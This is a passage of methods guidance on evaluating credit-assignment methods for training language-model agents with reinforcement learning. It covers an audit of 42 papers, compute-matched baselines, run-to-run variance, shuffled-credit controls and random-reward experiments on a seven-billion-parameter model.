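Many papers leave out information readers need to judge a comparison. Zhang's *From Reasoning to Agentic* includes an audit of 42 papers on credit assignment.

| What the paper reports | Papers, of 42 |
|---|---|
| A baseline that gives credit to whole attempts | 40 |
| A test with the credit component removed or changed | 39 |
| A numerical measure of the method's extra cost | 21 |
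| The same model, data and budget for the baseline | 19 |
| Uncertainty from repeated training | 10 |

Another 21 papers only partly matched the model, data and budget, and 21 reported no uncertainty. The 42 papers are not a random sample, so these shares may not hold for the whole field.

The compared methods should start from the same model and use the same tasks, outcome reward, optimiser and total compute, including replays, judge calls and critic training. If a method replays decisions, the baseline should use the same amount of compute to collect more attempts, as in the main comparison in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*.

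Agents given equal compute can still get different amounts of training. Haiyue Zhang also trained agents with different credit rules under identical compute budgets. The program dropped steps with zero credit, so some agents got 112 optimiser updates per round and others got 8. The divergence in the agents' behaviour tracked these differences in training more closely than the content of the credit. Researchers should therefore report the number of updates and the total credit, and tune the learning rate separately for each method.

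Each method needs several training runs because luck can easily produce a gain of a few points. If success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two methods with three runs each has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a five-point gain would be only about twice the standard error. Eight runs each would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points. Evaluation also adds noise. When Zhou and colleagues re-evaluated the same four trained models, the scores changed by 4 to 16 points, so methods should be evaluated on the same tasks in the same session.

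### Shuffled credit

A shuffled control takes the scores a method gives the steps in an attempt and reassigns them to those steps at random. If the flight lookup, weather query and final answer get 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the control might give them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The total and spread stay the same, so if both versions train equally good agents, the method's gain didn't come from finding the right steps. In the invented example at the start of this section, the control would reach the same 65 per cent on average.

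Shuffling is a real test only if it changes the scores enough. If a judge gives nearly every step the same score, the shuffled version is almost identical to the original. Turns also differ in length, so moving a high score from a short tool call to a long answer applies it to more tokens and can change the size of the update. Researchers can measure both effects before training.

A well-designed experiment can still be inconclusive if it is too small. Haiyue Zhang compared seven kinds of training, including outcome rewards, hindsight ratios, judge scores, shuffled and inverted scores, and a rough form of replay credit. No version reliably beat the untrained model, which solved 42.2 per cent of 128 test tasks. The hindsight version finished 2.3 points below its shuffled control. But with one run per version, the experiment could detect only differences of about 12 points or more, so it can't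 show that the methods are equally good.

### Random rewards

Shuffling the credit scores among steps tests whether the method assigned them to the right steps. Replacing the outcome reward with a random one tests whether the outcome reward contributes anything, because training can raise accuracy even when the reward is unrelated to the answer.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, studied this on synthetic arithmetic problems without tools. They trained two versions of a seven-billion-parameter model on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination. One version came from the end of the model's main pretraining, and the other from slightly later, after it had begun training on more selective data.

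| Version trained | Accuracy before (%) | Source of responses | Average gain (points) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 2.5 | Earlier version | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | 2.5 | Later version | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later | 13.5 | Earlier version | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | 13.5 | Later version | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The rewards contained no information about which answers were correct, so the difference between the two versions must come from the models themselves. Mao and colleagues argue that the later version already had abilities it didn't reliably use, and that some random updates happened to bring them out. The prompt also mattered when a still later version, which started at 20.5 per cent, trained on random text in place of the problems. Its best run reached 68.5 per cent when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but no evaluation exceeded 23 per cent when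 the whole prompt was random.

Reporting only the best run can be very misleading. One run took the later version to 80 per cent on responses that produced an average gain of only 4.5 points. That run alone could make almost any reward appear to produce a dramatic improvement.

These experiments do not show how often random rewards help tool-using agents, but researchers can test this with little extra design work by shuffling the real rewards among the attempts in each group. Shuffling keeps the number of successes and the size of the advantages the same. If an agent improves as much with the shuffled rewards as with the real ones, it has not learned from the verifier, and researchers can't attribute the gain to a credit method that divides those rewards among steps.
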